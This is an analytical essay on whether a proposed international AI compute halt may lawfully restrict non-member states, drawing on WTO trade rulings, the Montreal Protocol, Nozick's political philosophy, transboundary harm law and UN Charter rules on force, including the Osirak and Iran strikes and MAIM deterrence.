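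Shrimp nets can trap and drown sea turtles. The United States required its shrimp trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, and a law known as Section 609 banned shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). No treaty had created the ban, so the case is a good test of when one country may use trade to influence how others behave.

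WTO rules generally forbid import bans, but they allow exceptions for purposes such as conserving exhaustible natural resources. A measure that qualifies must still avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail", and must not be a disguised restriction on trade. In a dispute over a US law that restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, a WTO panel held that a country could not use these exceptions to make access to its market depend on other governments' policies. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in October 1998 because that reading would have made most of the exceptions useless. It accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource and that the American aim was legitimate, but ruled against the United States because of how it had applied the law.

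American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme that the United States used at home, whatever their own conditions. They refused shrimp caught in an uncertified country's waters, even when the foreign boats had used the approved devices. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and thought it suggested that the United States cared more about getting other governments to adopt its rules than about the turtles.

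The United States had also treated exporting countries unevenly. It negotiated a turtle convention with other countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four that complained. Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean had three years to introduce the devices and received far more technical help. The others had four months, although India alone estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. A country that applied for certification had no formal hearing, received no written reasons and could not appeal. A rejected country could find out only by noticing that its name was missing from a published list.

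The United States revised its guidelines in 1999 but kept the law. A country could now qualify with a programme "comparable in effectiveness", even one that did not use the devices. Officials would explain a preliminary refusal, suggest what the country could do to qualify, and consider its reply. The United States also took part in talks on protecting Indian Ocean turtles, which produced a draft memorandum in Malaysia in July 2000.

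Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could impose a ban. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in October 2001, reasoning that such a requirement would give any country in the talks a veto. The United States had to make comparable efforts to negotiate with each group of countries, but it did not have to reach an agreement. The Appellate Body upheld the ban on condition that the United States continued to make serious efforts in good faith.

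The rulings were unpopular with many governments, partly for procedural reasons. Raghavan (1998), in *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction*, reported that a range of members accused the judges of exceeding their powers. Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), in *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, found that the embargo had a negligible effect on India's economy, since the devices cost little. They worried more that the rulings had endorsed unilateral measures to protect the global commons. That worry seems fair, because even after 2001 American officials decided which countries' turtle protection was adequate.

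A compute halt would restrict exports, and WTO rules also generally forbid export bans. The halt's members would probably rely on a separate exception for national security. A WTO panel held in 2019 that judges may review the use of this exception to some extent, but the United States rejects such review, and the Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A halt could therefore escape the test from the WTO's shrimp-turtle case in practice, but the test would still be a good guide to whether the halt treated outsiders fairly.

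### Judging conduct or judging membership

Under all of these regimes, an outsider can keep some or all of its trade by following the same rules as members. A non-party that met the ozone limits could trade with members, and a state outside a fishing organisation can fish if it applies the organisation's rules. The requirements are published, so an outsider knows what it would have to change, and the treaties are open to new members. The nuclear clubs also publish their lists, but their members decide who may join.

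A trade restriction is easier to justify to the state it targets if it depends on that state's conduct rather than its membership. Members of the Montreal Protocol can point to damage to the ozone layer when they refuse to trade with a country that makes CFCs. They would not have that reason if the country had stopped making CFCs but stayed out because it disliked the protocol's voting rules. In the turtle case, the United States banned shrimp caught without harming turtles because of the country they came from. A halt body that refused chips to a state with a perfect record would make much the same mistake.

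A membership test still has some advantages. Members pay for inspectors and accept duties that outsiders avoid, so fewer states may join if outsiders can get the same chips. Checking a list of members is also quicker and leaves less room for favouritism. But the Montreal Protocol exempted complying non-members from its trade restrictions, and every state still joined. A halt body could address free riding by charging non-members for the cost of checking their compliance.

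A government may also have a principled reason to comply without joining. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues obliges each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-party states. India might accept the limits on training but refuse to promise in advance not to obstruct an operation against a neighbour. A conduct test would let it do this and still get chips, but the draft would deny it chips unless it accepted the whole agreement.

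### Proving compliance without joining

Reporting its chips might allow a non-member to show that it keeps within the limits. A halt body could compare the government's inventory with exporters' records of how many chips they shipped. This may be enough for a country with very few chips. But a hundred H100s running together at full capacity could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in only about four months, and the inventory would not show whether anyone had done so.

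Scientists could check compliance with the ozone treaty by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 American scientists reported that the concentration of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected, and a later study traced much of the extra pollution to eastern China, although China was a party and had reported no such production. A secret training run releases nothing that researchers could measure from another continent, so self-reported data would be much weaker evidence of compliance with a compute halt than it was for CFCs.

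The non-member could instead report partly through hardware that records what its chips are running. This might let a government prove that it was running weather forecasts, for example, without admitting foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues already plan to verify how members use chips as well as where the chips are. But the equipment would have to resist tampering by a government that had physical possession of it, and someone would probably still need to visit occasionally to check it. The government would also want assurance that the equipment could not spy on it or switch its chips off.

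If inspectors do have to visit, a non-member might accept a team from countries it trusts instead of one from the halt body. CITES relies on the non-member's own scientific institutions, but these would not be independent enough here. The team could tell the halt body whether the state had exceeded a limit and keep everything else confidential. A state that would not accept even this could rent computing time at a data centre abroad, where inspectors would supervise its use, but the state would then depend on the host country to keep the service running.

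Under all of these options, a state with a large cluster must accept some form of outside checking to prove its compliance. There is precedent for this in the Fish Stocks Agreement, which requires states to monitor their ships through measures that include inspection schemes, observers and, where appropriate, satellite transmitters, and requires ships to admit authorised inspectors from other states. A halt body could fairly insist on strong proof, because MIRI believes that one missed project could be fatal, whereas one missed shipment of CFCs would not be. The body would have a much weaker case for also requiring the state to sign the treaty.

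### Whether MIRI's rule meets the Montreal standard

Article I of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues denies the relevant chips to non-parties "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". It has no equivalent of paragraph 8, so a non-party that stayed under every limit, published its inventory and admitted inspectors would lose access just as a non-party openly training a forbidden model would.

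The rule is also broader than the ozone bans, which restricted what members could trade with non-members. Article I restricts who may own or operate AI chips, including chips a country bought years earlier or made itself. The rule could fit within the law on treaties and non-members if it were only a refusal to sell, but no treaty can give itself the authority to ban non-members from owning chips.

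A country can sign an inspection agreement without joining the organisation that sends the inspectors, and India accepted nuclear inspectors at its civilian reactors without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So it would not be enough for MIRI to reply that the article covers only chips that would be dangerous "if unsupervised", and that joining is how a state accepts supervision. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes closer to the Montreal standard, at least where he makes compliance the condition of supply.

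The MIRI Technical Governance Team has argued that a halt can work without every country adopting it if a coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That argument concerns states outside the coalition that cannot get enough chips, so it leaves open how to deal with those that have enough. It also suggests that the halt could survive a few states complying without signing, provided the coalition could verify their compliance.

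One added paragraph could create an exemption that lets a non-member buy and keep chips as long as it observed the same limits, accepted equivalent checks and kept cooperating. It would matter a great deal who decides whether a state qualifies. Under the ozone protocol, a meeting of all the parties decides, whereas under the November draft the decision would presumably fall to the United States and China. A refusal would need written reasons and some form of appeal, since the lack of both was one reason the American turtle rule failed in 1998.

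The two governments would also have to negotiate seriously with other states before cutting them off. Drawing up the terms alone and giving everyone else four months to sign would repeat much of what the United States did to the shrimp exporters. They would need to offer countries such as Brazil or Malaysia a real chance to change the terms, enough time to adapt, and the same technical help they gave friendly countries. They would not need every country's agreement, since the 2001 ruling rejected that demand.

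## Danger to others as a ground for constraint and for force

A halt body might have no authority over a non-member and still be entitled to stop it from endangering everyone else. The argument for this has three premises:

1. No state may impose a grave risk on people in other countries.
2. Training AI models above some scale imposes such a risk.
3. The people at risk, or their governments, may stop a state from imposing it, without its consent, by necessary and proportionate means.

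If all three are true, other governments may stop a non-member's large training runs regardless of what it has signed. A measure is necessary if no milder measure would work, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents.

### How far the premises go

Almost everyone accepts that a state may not gravely endanger its neighbours, but some governments do so every day. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an accidental war between two of them could kill people worldwide, yet few people conclude that other states may bomb their missile silos. Defenders of these arsenals say they prevent wars, and a government training large models could likewise say the models will cure diseases. The prohibition is more plausible if it covers only risks that the benefits don't justify. But then someone has to weigh the benefits against the risks, and the people who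 benefit may not be the people at risk.

In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people may expose one another to the ordinary risks that everyone creates, as drivers do, but that someone who creates a much greater risk than he faces from others must pay for the harm. By this test, a country that trained enormous models while everyone else had stopped could not justify the risk it imposed on its neighbours. The United States would have little standing to object if American companies were training larger models. The argument from risk also applies whether or not a country is a member. It would allow Brazil to stop a project in California just as it would allow the United States to stop one in Brazil, though Brazil has no means of doing so.

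Researchers disagree sharply about whether large training runs are dangerous, and the argument holds only if they are. A run with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people would cause eight million deaths in expectation, which would justify very severe measures. At one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, which is in the range of ordinary industrial projects. Nobody can measure this probability directly, so two governments could accept the same principle and disagree completely about whether it applies.

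The danger must also exist at the compute limit the halt body enforces. Many existing models exceed MIRI's cap, so the cap makes sense mainly as a safety margin, set low because nobody knows where the danger begins. To enforce that margin against a state that never agreed to it, the members would at least have to show that they couldn't safely wait to find out whether the state's training run was dangerous.

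Even if a danger is real, there is still the question of who may act on it. If every government may act on its own estimate, some will attack harmless projects by mistake, and two rivals could attack each other's projects. The right to stop a state also applies only if that state is imposing the risk. A country with a few hundred chips in its hospitals endangers nobody, and the three premises don't justify taking those chips. To justify that, a halt body would need a further argument about risks that might arise later.

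### Nozick's independents

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considered a similar problem among individuals. He imagined a place without a government, where people pay a "protective association" to defend their rights. One association comes to dominate, but a few "independents" refuse to join it and instead enforce their rights themselves. An independent who thinks that a client of the association robbed him may try to punish the client, who may be innocent.

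If the association waited to punish the independent until after he had acted wrongly, its client might already be dead. Nozick thought that a high enough probability of wrongful punishment, even short of certainty, must justify stopping the independent until the association has determined the facts. This supports a temporary stop better than a permanent one. By the same reasoning, others could demand a pause in a suspicious training run while inspectors examined the project, but this reasoning alone would not justify destroying the data centre.

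Nozick thought that anyone may resist a dangerously unreliable procedure. In his view, the dominant association has no special right to do so and differs only in having the power to enforce its judgement on everyone. Likewise, control over the chip supply would not make the American and Chinese view of the danger more accurate than Brazil's.

He did not say exactly how high the probability must be, and he doubted that a theory of natural rights could draw the line in a principled way. A halt body would have the same difficulty, and picking a round number of FLOP would not avoid it.

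Nozick also thought the association owed the independent compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that nobody may sacrifice one person for the greater benefit of others, because each person has a separate life to lead. He therefore could not justify restricting the independent just by showing that the clients gained more than the independent lost. According to Reason's review of his book, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, his solution was that people may prohibit a risky act if they compensate those they stop for the resulting disadvantages. The review's example is a machine on its owner's land that will probably never explode but might destroy the whole neighbourhood.

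Nozick's own example was a man with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. He might have driven for years without hurting anyone, and he loses his mobility to make them safer. Nozick thought they should pay for his taxis, minus what he saves by not running a car. Nozick did not extend this compensation to someone who plays Russian roulette on strangers, because forbidding it takes away nothing important to ordinary life.

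Letting people forbid an act only if they pay compensation looks unstable. If they have a right to forbid the act, it seems they needn't pay, and if they have no such right, paying shouldn't give them one. Nozick anticipated this objection and answered that a right can be conditional, so people may forbid certain acts only if they compensate. That seems reasonable, since a city may be entitled to take a house for a flood barrier, but only if it pays the owner.

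### What a harmless state would be owed

Suppose a country with no dangerous project orders 2,000 H100s for medical imaging, weather forecasts and translation into its national languages, and the halt's members block the order. The members have a reason to refuse, because those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days at full capacity. But the country resembles the epileptic more than the man playing Russian roulette, because it wants to do something useful that others do, and the members forbid it because of what might happen.

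Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if the other party had not acted. For prohibiting a risky act, he required compensation only for the person's disadvantage, meaning how much worse off they are than people normally are. If a country would have got a benefit of 100 from its cluster but is left with 20, while members still get 70 from computing under the halt, full compensation would be 80 (100 − 20). The members would owe only 50 (70 − 20), because the halt reduces their own benefit by 30 as well.

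Nozick also assumed that the injured person takes reasonable steps to limit the loss. If the country could have raised *L* to 40 by renting supervised computing time abroad but refused out of pride, the members would owe 30.

Money would be of little use to the country if nobody would sell it what it needed. The members could instead give it computing time in a supervised data centre, or access to existing models for its hospitals, which would meet the need without giving it a cluster it could misuse. They would have to guarantee the supply, since the country would depend on its host. MIRI's draft on the If Anyone Builds It website allows voluntary contributions to pay for beneficial uses of safe AI in member states, but provides nothing comparable for non-members.

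NVIDIA would gladly sell the chips to non-members, so the member governments would be forbidding a trade that both sides wanted. Nozick would count this as a prohibition, even if the members objected that they were only declining to sell and that a shop owes nothing to people it turns away.

The member states might also say that the halt makes the country safer and that this is compensation enough. Nozick rejected a similar argument. He imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining one another over a public address system, and he denied that a resident who had enjoyed listening must give up a day to take his turn. If people can't demand something in return for a benefit someone never asked for, the member states could hardly deduct the country's increased safety from what they owe it.

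A worse problem is that a government might start a dangerous project to be paid to stop. Nozick treated such a bargain as close to blackmail, because the buyer gets nothing except relief from a threat that the seller created for the purpose. The members could reduce the temptation by basing compensation on a country's civilian needs, such as the number of patients its hospitals treat, rather than on the size of the cluster it had planned.

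Nozick was writing about individuals, and a state is a less suitable recipient of compensation because a dictator could keep a cash payment for himself. That is another reason to provide the services directly. But Nozick's basic claim still applies well enough to states. If a halt makes billions of people safer partly by taking something useful from a harmless country, those people should not leave that country to bear the loss alone.

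### The duty to prevent harm across borders

International law also forbids states to let serious harm cross their borders. This duty is customary, so it binds even states that have signed no treaty.

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes such injury in another, if the consequences are serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It also imposed controls on how the smelter operated. The tribunal could enforce Canada's duty only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration, though the duty itself did not depend on consent.

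Britain's case against Albania is even more relevant to a halt. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1949 that Albania must have known of the mines and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of others. But the court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy went back to sweep the channel without permission, partly to collect evidence. The judgment therefore supports a duty not to harbour dangers, but it counts against any right of other states to enter and remove them.

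The court recognised in 1996 that the duty protected the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, it said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another's environment.

### The 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice gave its fullest account of the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court applied the duty to a global problem that all states contribute to and suffer from, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct harm, such as smoke drifting over a border.

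The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent harm but does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, including harm in the distant future, though less is expected of poorer states. A state must not delay prevention because the science is uncertain, and it fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". It must also assess risky projects beforehand and sometimes notify and consult the states they could affect.

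Much of this would help an advocate of a compute halt. A small chance of an enormous harm would call for great care, and a government could not use disagreement among experts as an excuse. But the opinion concerns the environment, so a court would have to extend the duty to cover deaths caused by an AI system. That seems a modest step after the Corfu Channel case, which did not concern pollution, though no international court has taken it.

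The evidence is also different. The court set a stringent standard for climate change because it considered the risk "indisputably established", relying on reports that governments had accepted as the best available science. It would probably require less of a state whose AI projects posed a disputed risk. Such a state might have to study the danger, supervise its laboratories, warn its neighbours and negotiate with them, but it would not necessarily have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP.

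The court also said that customary duties are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. As Foster points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, those duties would therefore still bind the United States after it left the Paris Agreement. A non-party that cooperates with the treaty states in an equivalent way may, in some instances, count as fulfilling its customary duties. One that doesn't has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply.

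This is the best legal support a halt body could find for making demands on a non-member. The court said explicitly that states need not conclude treaties, though they must make good-faith efforts to act together. The non-member would not have to join, but it would have to match the members' efforts or prove that its own policies were enough. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply with its limits works in much the same way.

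A new halt would not have this support immediately. Nearly every state has joined the UN climate convention, and the court relied on their general practice to determine what custom requires of the rest. An agreement between the United States and China would be evidence only of what two governments had decided. If 150 states had observed a compute cap for years, a court might well put a similar burden of proof on the few that refused.

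### What others may do about a breach

A state injured by a breach of international law may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade concession it has promised. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures must aim to make the other state comply, must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and may not involve force. If a non-member's training run breached the duty to prevent harm, switching off its chips until the run ended might qualify, but destroying them would be much harder to defend.

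A government can also plead necessity if breaking a duty is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary tried this when it abandoned a dam project on the Danube it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, saying it feared environmental damage. The ICJ accepted in 1997 that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but it found Hungary's fears too uncertain. Advocates of a halt could therefore argue that a distant danger from AI is imminent, but they would struggle to show that it is certain. The Commission's rules also do not let a state plead necessity to excuse aggression.

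### When the Charter allows force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately.

The usual test for whether a state may strike first comes from an incident in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test but claimed to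 have met it.

Some lawyers believe Article 51 replaced this test and that a state must now wait until an attack has begun. Others think the older right survives, so a state may act when an attack is imminent. A UN panel of former officials and diplomats took the second view in 2004 but said that a government facing a more distant threat should go to the Security Council. Lawyers often call a strike against an imminent attack "pre-emptive" and one against a danger that may develop later "preventive". Governments tend to describe both as pre-emptive because that term sounds more lawful.

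### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and that attacking it after it started up could spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had never joined.

Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said Iraq was entitled to redress. But it imposed no penalties, and Israel paid no compensation. Governments evidently did not accept that a state may destroy a facility because its owner might build a weapon there in a few years.

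The attack may also have made the danger worse. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's nuclear weapons effort was unfocused before 1981 and became secret and much more determined afterwards. Inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Others reply that Iraq would have wanted a bomb anyway and that losing the reactor delayed its effort.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. The day before Israel's attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. But *Neither preemptive nor legal, US-Israeli strikes on Iran have blown up international law* (Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres, 2026) reports that the American intelligence chief had testified in March that Iran was not pursuing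 a nuclear weapon, and that the head of the IAEA agreed. The Security Council's failure to condemn the strikes proves little, because the United States could have vetoed any resolution. After the strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors, so other governments knew less about its uranium than before.

The strikes set the programme back by months, and on 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again. Two days earlier, American and Iranian negotiators had finished a round of talks in Geneva and agreed to continue. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and at least 115 children at a school in Minab, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026). The United States struck southern Iran in June, and Iran retaliated, citing its own right of self-defence, according to the Times of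 Oman's *Tehran cites UN self-defence clause for retaliatory strikes on US* (2026).

Israel called the February attack "preventive", which Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres say has no legal basis. Chris Gevers, a South African international lawyer, told the Mail & Guardian that the legal test is whether an attack is imminent, and that having dangerous capabilities is not enough. Finucane (2026), in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, argued that the American letter to the Security Council identified no legal basis. He is a former State Department lawyer, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the United States.

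Grunstein, in *War against Iran*, defends the attack on Iran as lawful self-defence. He argues that Iran had been waging war on the United States for almost 47 years, so a new phase of the fighting did not require a new imminent threat. He also argues that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon, and that its closure of the Strait of Hormuz confirmed the threat. The closure is weak evidence, because Iran closed the strait after being attacked. Even if he is right about the continuing war, that argument would not justify force against a non-member that had never fought anyone.

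In its statement of 4 May 2026, the Non-Aligned Movement called any attack or threat of attack on peaceful nuclear facilities, including those under construction, "a grave violation of international law". It wants a binding treaty against such attacks. Its members in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably object at least as strongly to attacks on data centres, since many more of them have data centres than reactors.

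### MIRI's appeal to self-defence

MIRI's online draft bases its protective actions on Article 51 and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act pre-emptively. The usual claim of self-defence responds to an armed attack, which is what Article 51 refers to. A company that lost control of its model would cause a disaster, but its government would not have attacked anyone. The legal rules on accidents and other hazards do not allow force.

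The draft also departs from the Caroline test, which requires the attack itself to be imminent. It lets a party act on "credible evidence" that a state is working on superintelligence or "imminently intends" to start. Under this wording, a party could bomb a data centre because training was about to begin, even if any catastrophe was years away.

MIRI replies, with good reason, that waiting would make defence impossible. A nuclear bomb harms nobody until someone decides to use it, and fear of retaliation may deter them. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, it could cause harm without anyone deciding to use it, and nobody could retaliate afterwards. The last chance to act might come during training. Israel also argued in 1981 that its last good chance was about to pass, but Iraq would still have needed years to build a bomb, and other countries could have deterred Iraq from using it.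 If governments had strong evidence that a particular training run would produce a superintelligence, and the state conducting it refused to pause it or admit inspectors, their moral case for force would be better than Israel's.

Evidence that a particular cluster is about to cause catastrophic harm would be very hard to get. The draft's commentary on If Anyone Builds It compares a non-signatory's creation of one superintelligence to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". That may be a fair comparison of the harm, but it doesn't show whether a particular cluster is about to cause it. American and Israeli officials had spied on Iran for decades, and inspectors had measured its uranium, yet governments still disagreed about what Iran intended. Outsiders would be able to measure much less about a non-member's training run.

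Proportionality would do little to restrain an attacker. Nozick considered a rule that caps the harm a defender may inflict at *f*(*H*), which rises with the expected harm *H* and is never less than *H*. The rule applies even if the person creating the danger is not to blame, so it would cover a laboratory that sincerely believed its model was safe. But even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, so the rule would easily permit a strike that killed thousands. Restraint would have to come from the requirement of necessity, which would rule out a strike if a pause, an inspection or a power cut would have been enough. The attacker would also have to count the risk of starting a war, which could kill a very large number of people if the other state had nuclear weapons.

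The draft requires force to be a last resort. Parties should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but they may skip these steps in an emergency. The draft also rules out regime change. The war with Iran gives reason to doubt that this limit would hold, because Donald Trump urged Iranians to take over their government during an operation that was supposed to stop a weapons programme.

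A further clause commits the parties not to treat measured protective actions as aggression, but it does not bind non-members. If the parties bombed a non-member's data centre without a legal right to do so, the non-member would be the victim of an armed attack. It could invoke Article 51 itself, and its allies could lawfully help to defend it.

Force might delay an AI project for longer than it delayed Iran's nuclear programme. A state that lost thousands of advanced chips would need to replace them, and the halt's members would control nearly all the suppliers. But the state's engineers could store copies of a partly trained model elsewhere, and other governments might respond to the attack by hiding their clusters, as Iraq hid its programme after the strike on its Osirak reactor.

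The Security Council offers a better legal route, because if it authorised force, the attackers would not have to stretch the meaning of self-defence. A halt body led by the United States and China could count on two of the five permanent members, but it would have to show its evidence to governments that were not on the halt's governing council. If it could not persuade them, that would be a strong reason to doubt that the evidence justified bombing.

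### Deterrence by sabotage

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which would not need a halt body. They expect that if one country tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, each country has a reason not to try.

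Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are so easy to damage that states would act against their rivals' projects even without a treaty. States would roughly begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and if these failed they might fire missiles at data centres or power plants. The three want governments to make this arrangement more stable by explaining in advance what they would attack and why, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection of one another's projects. This is not a compute halt, because countries could go on developing AI at a pace their rivals would tolerate.

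The proposal claims no authority over anyone and needs nobody's consent. It also treats the strongest powers more evenly than an embargo does, since China could threaten an American project as readily as the United States could threaten a Chinese one. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use, and the ICJ said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Openly threatening missile strikes on data centres would therefore be unlawful even if no strike followed, unless the threat was limited to cases of lawful self-defence. Sabotage too limited to count as force could still violate a state's sovereignty.

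The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A government knows when a nuclear weapon has hit one of its cities, and it retaliates afterwards. Under MAIM, it has to attack beforehand, when it judges that a rival is too close to a decisive advantage, and there may be no clear sign of that. Better training methods could let a project advance quickly without any visible change in its data centres. A nervous government might attack too early, while a confident one might conclude that its rival would never dare to attack.

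Many non-members would take part in MAIM only as possible targets. Brazil or Malaysia could not credibly threaten to disable a data centre in Texas, but the United States could disable one of theirs. Neither would get a vote on the threshold or a hearing before an attack. Under MIRI's draft, they would at least know in advance how large a training run could be. Under MAIM, they would have to guess what the strongest governments would tolerate, and that could change with how much each country feared the others.
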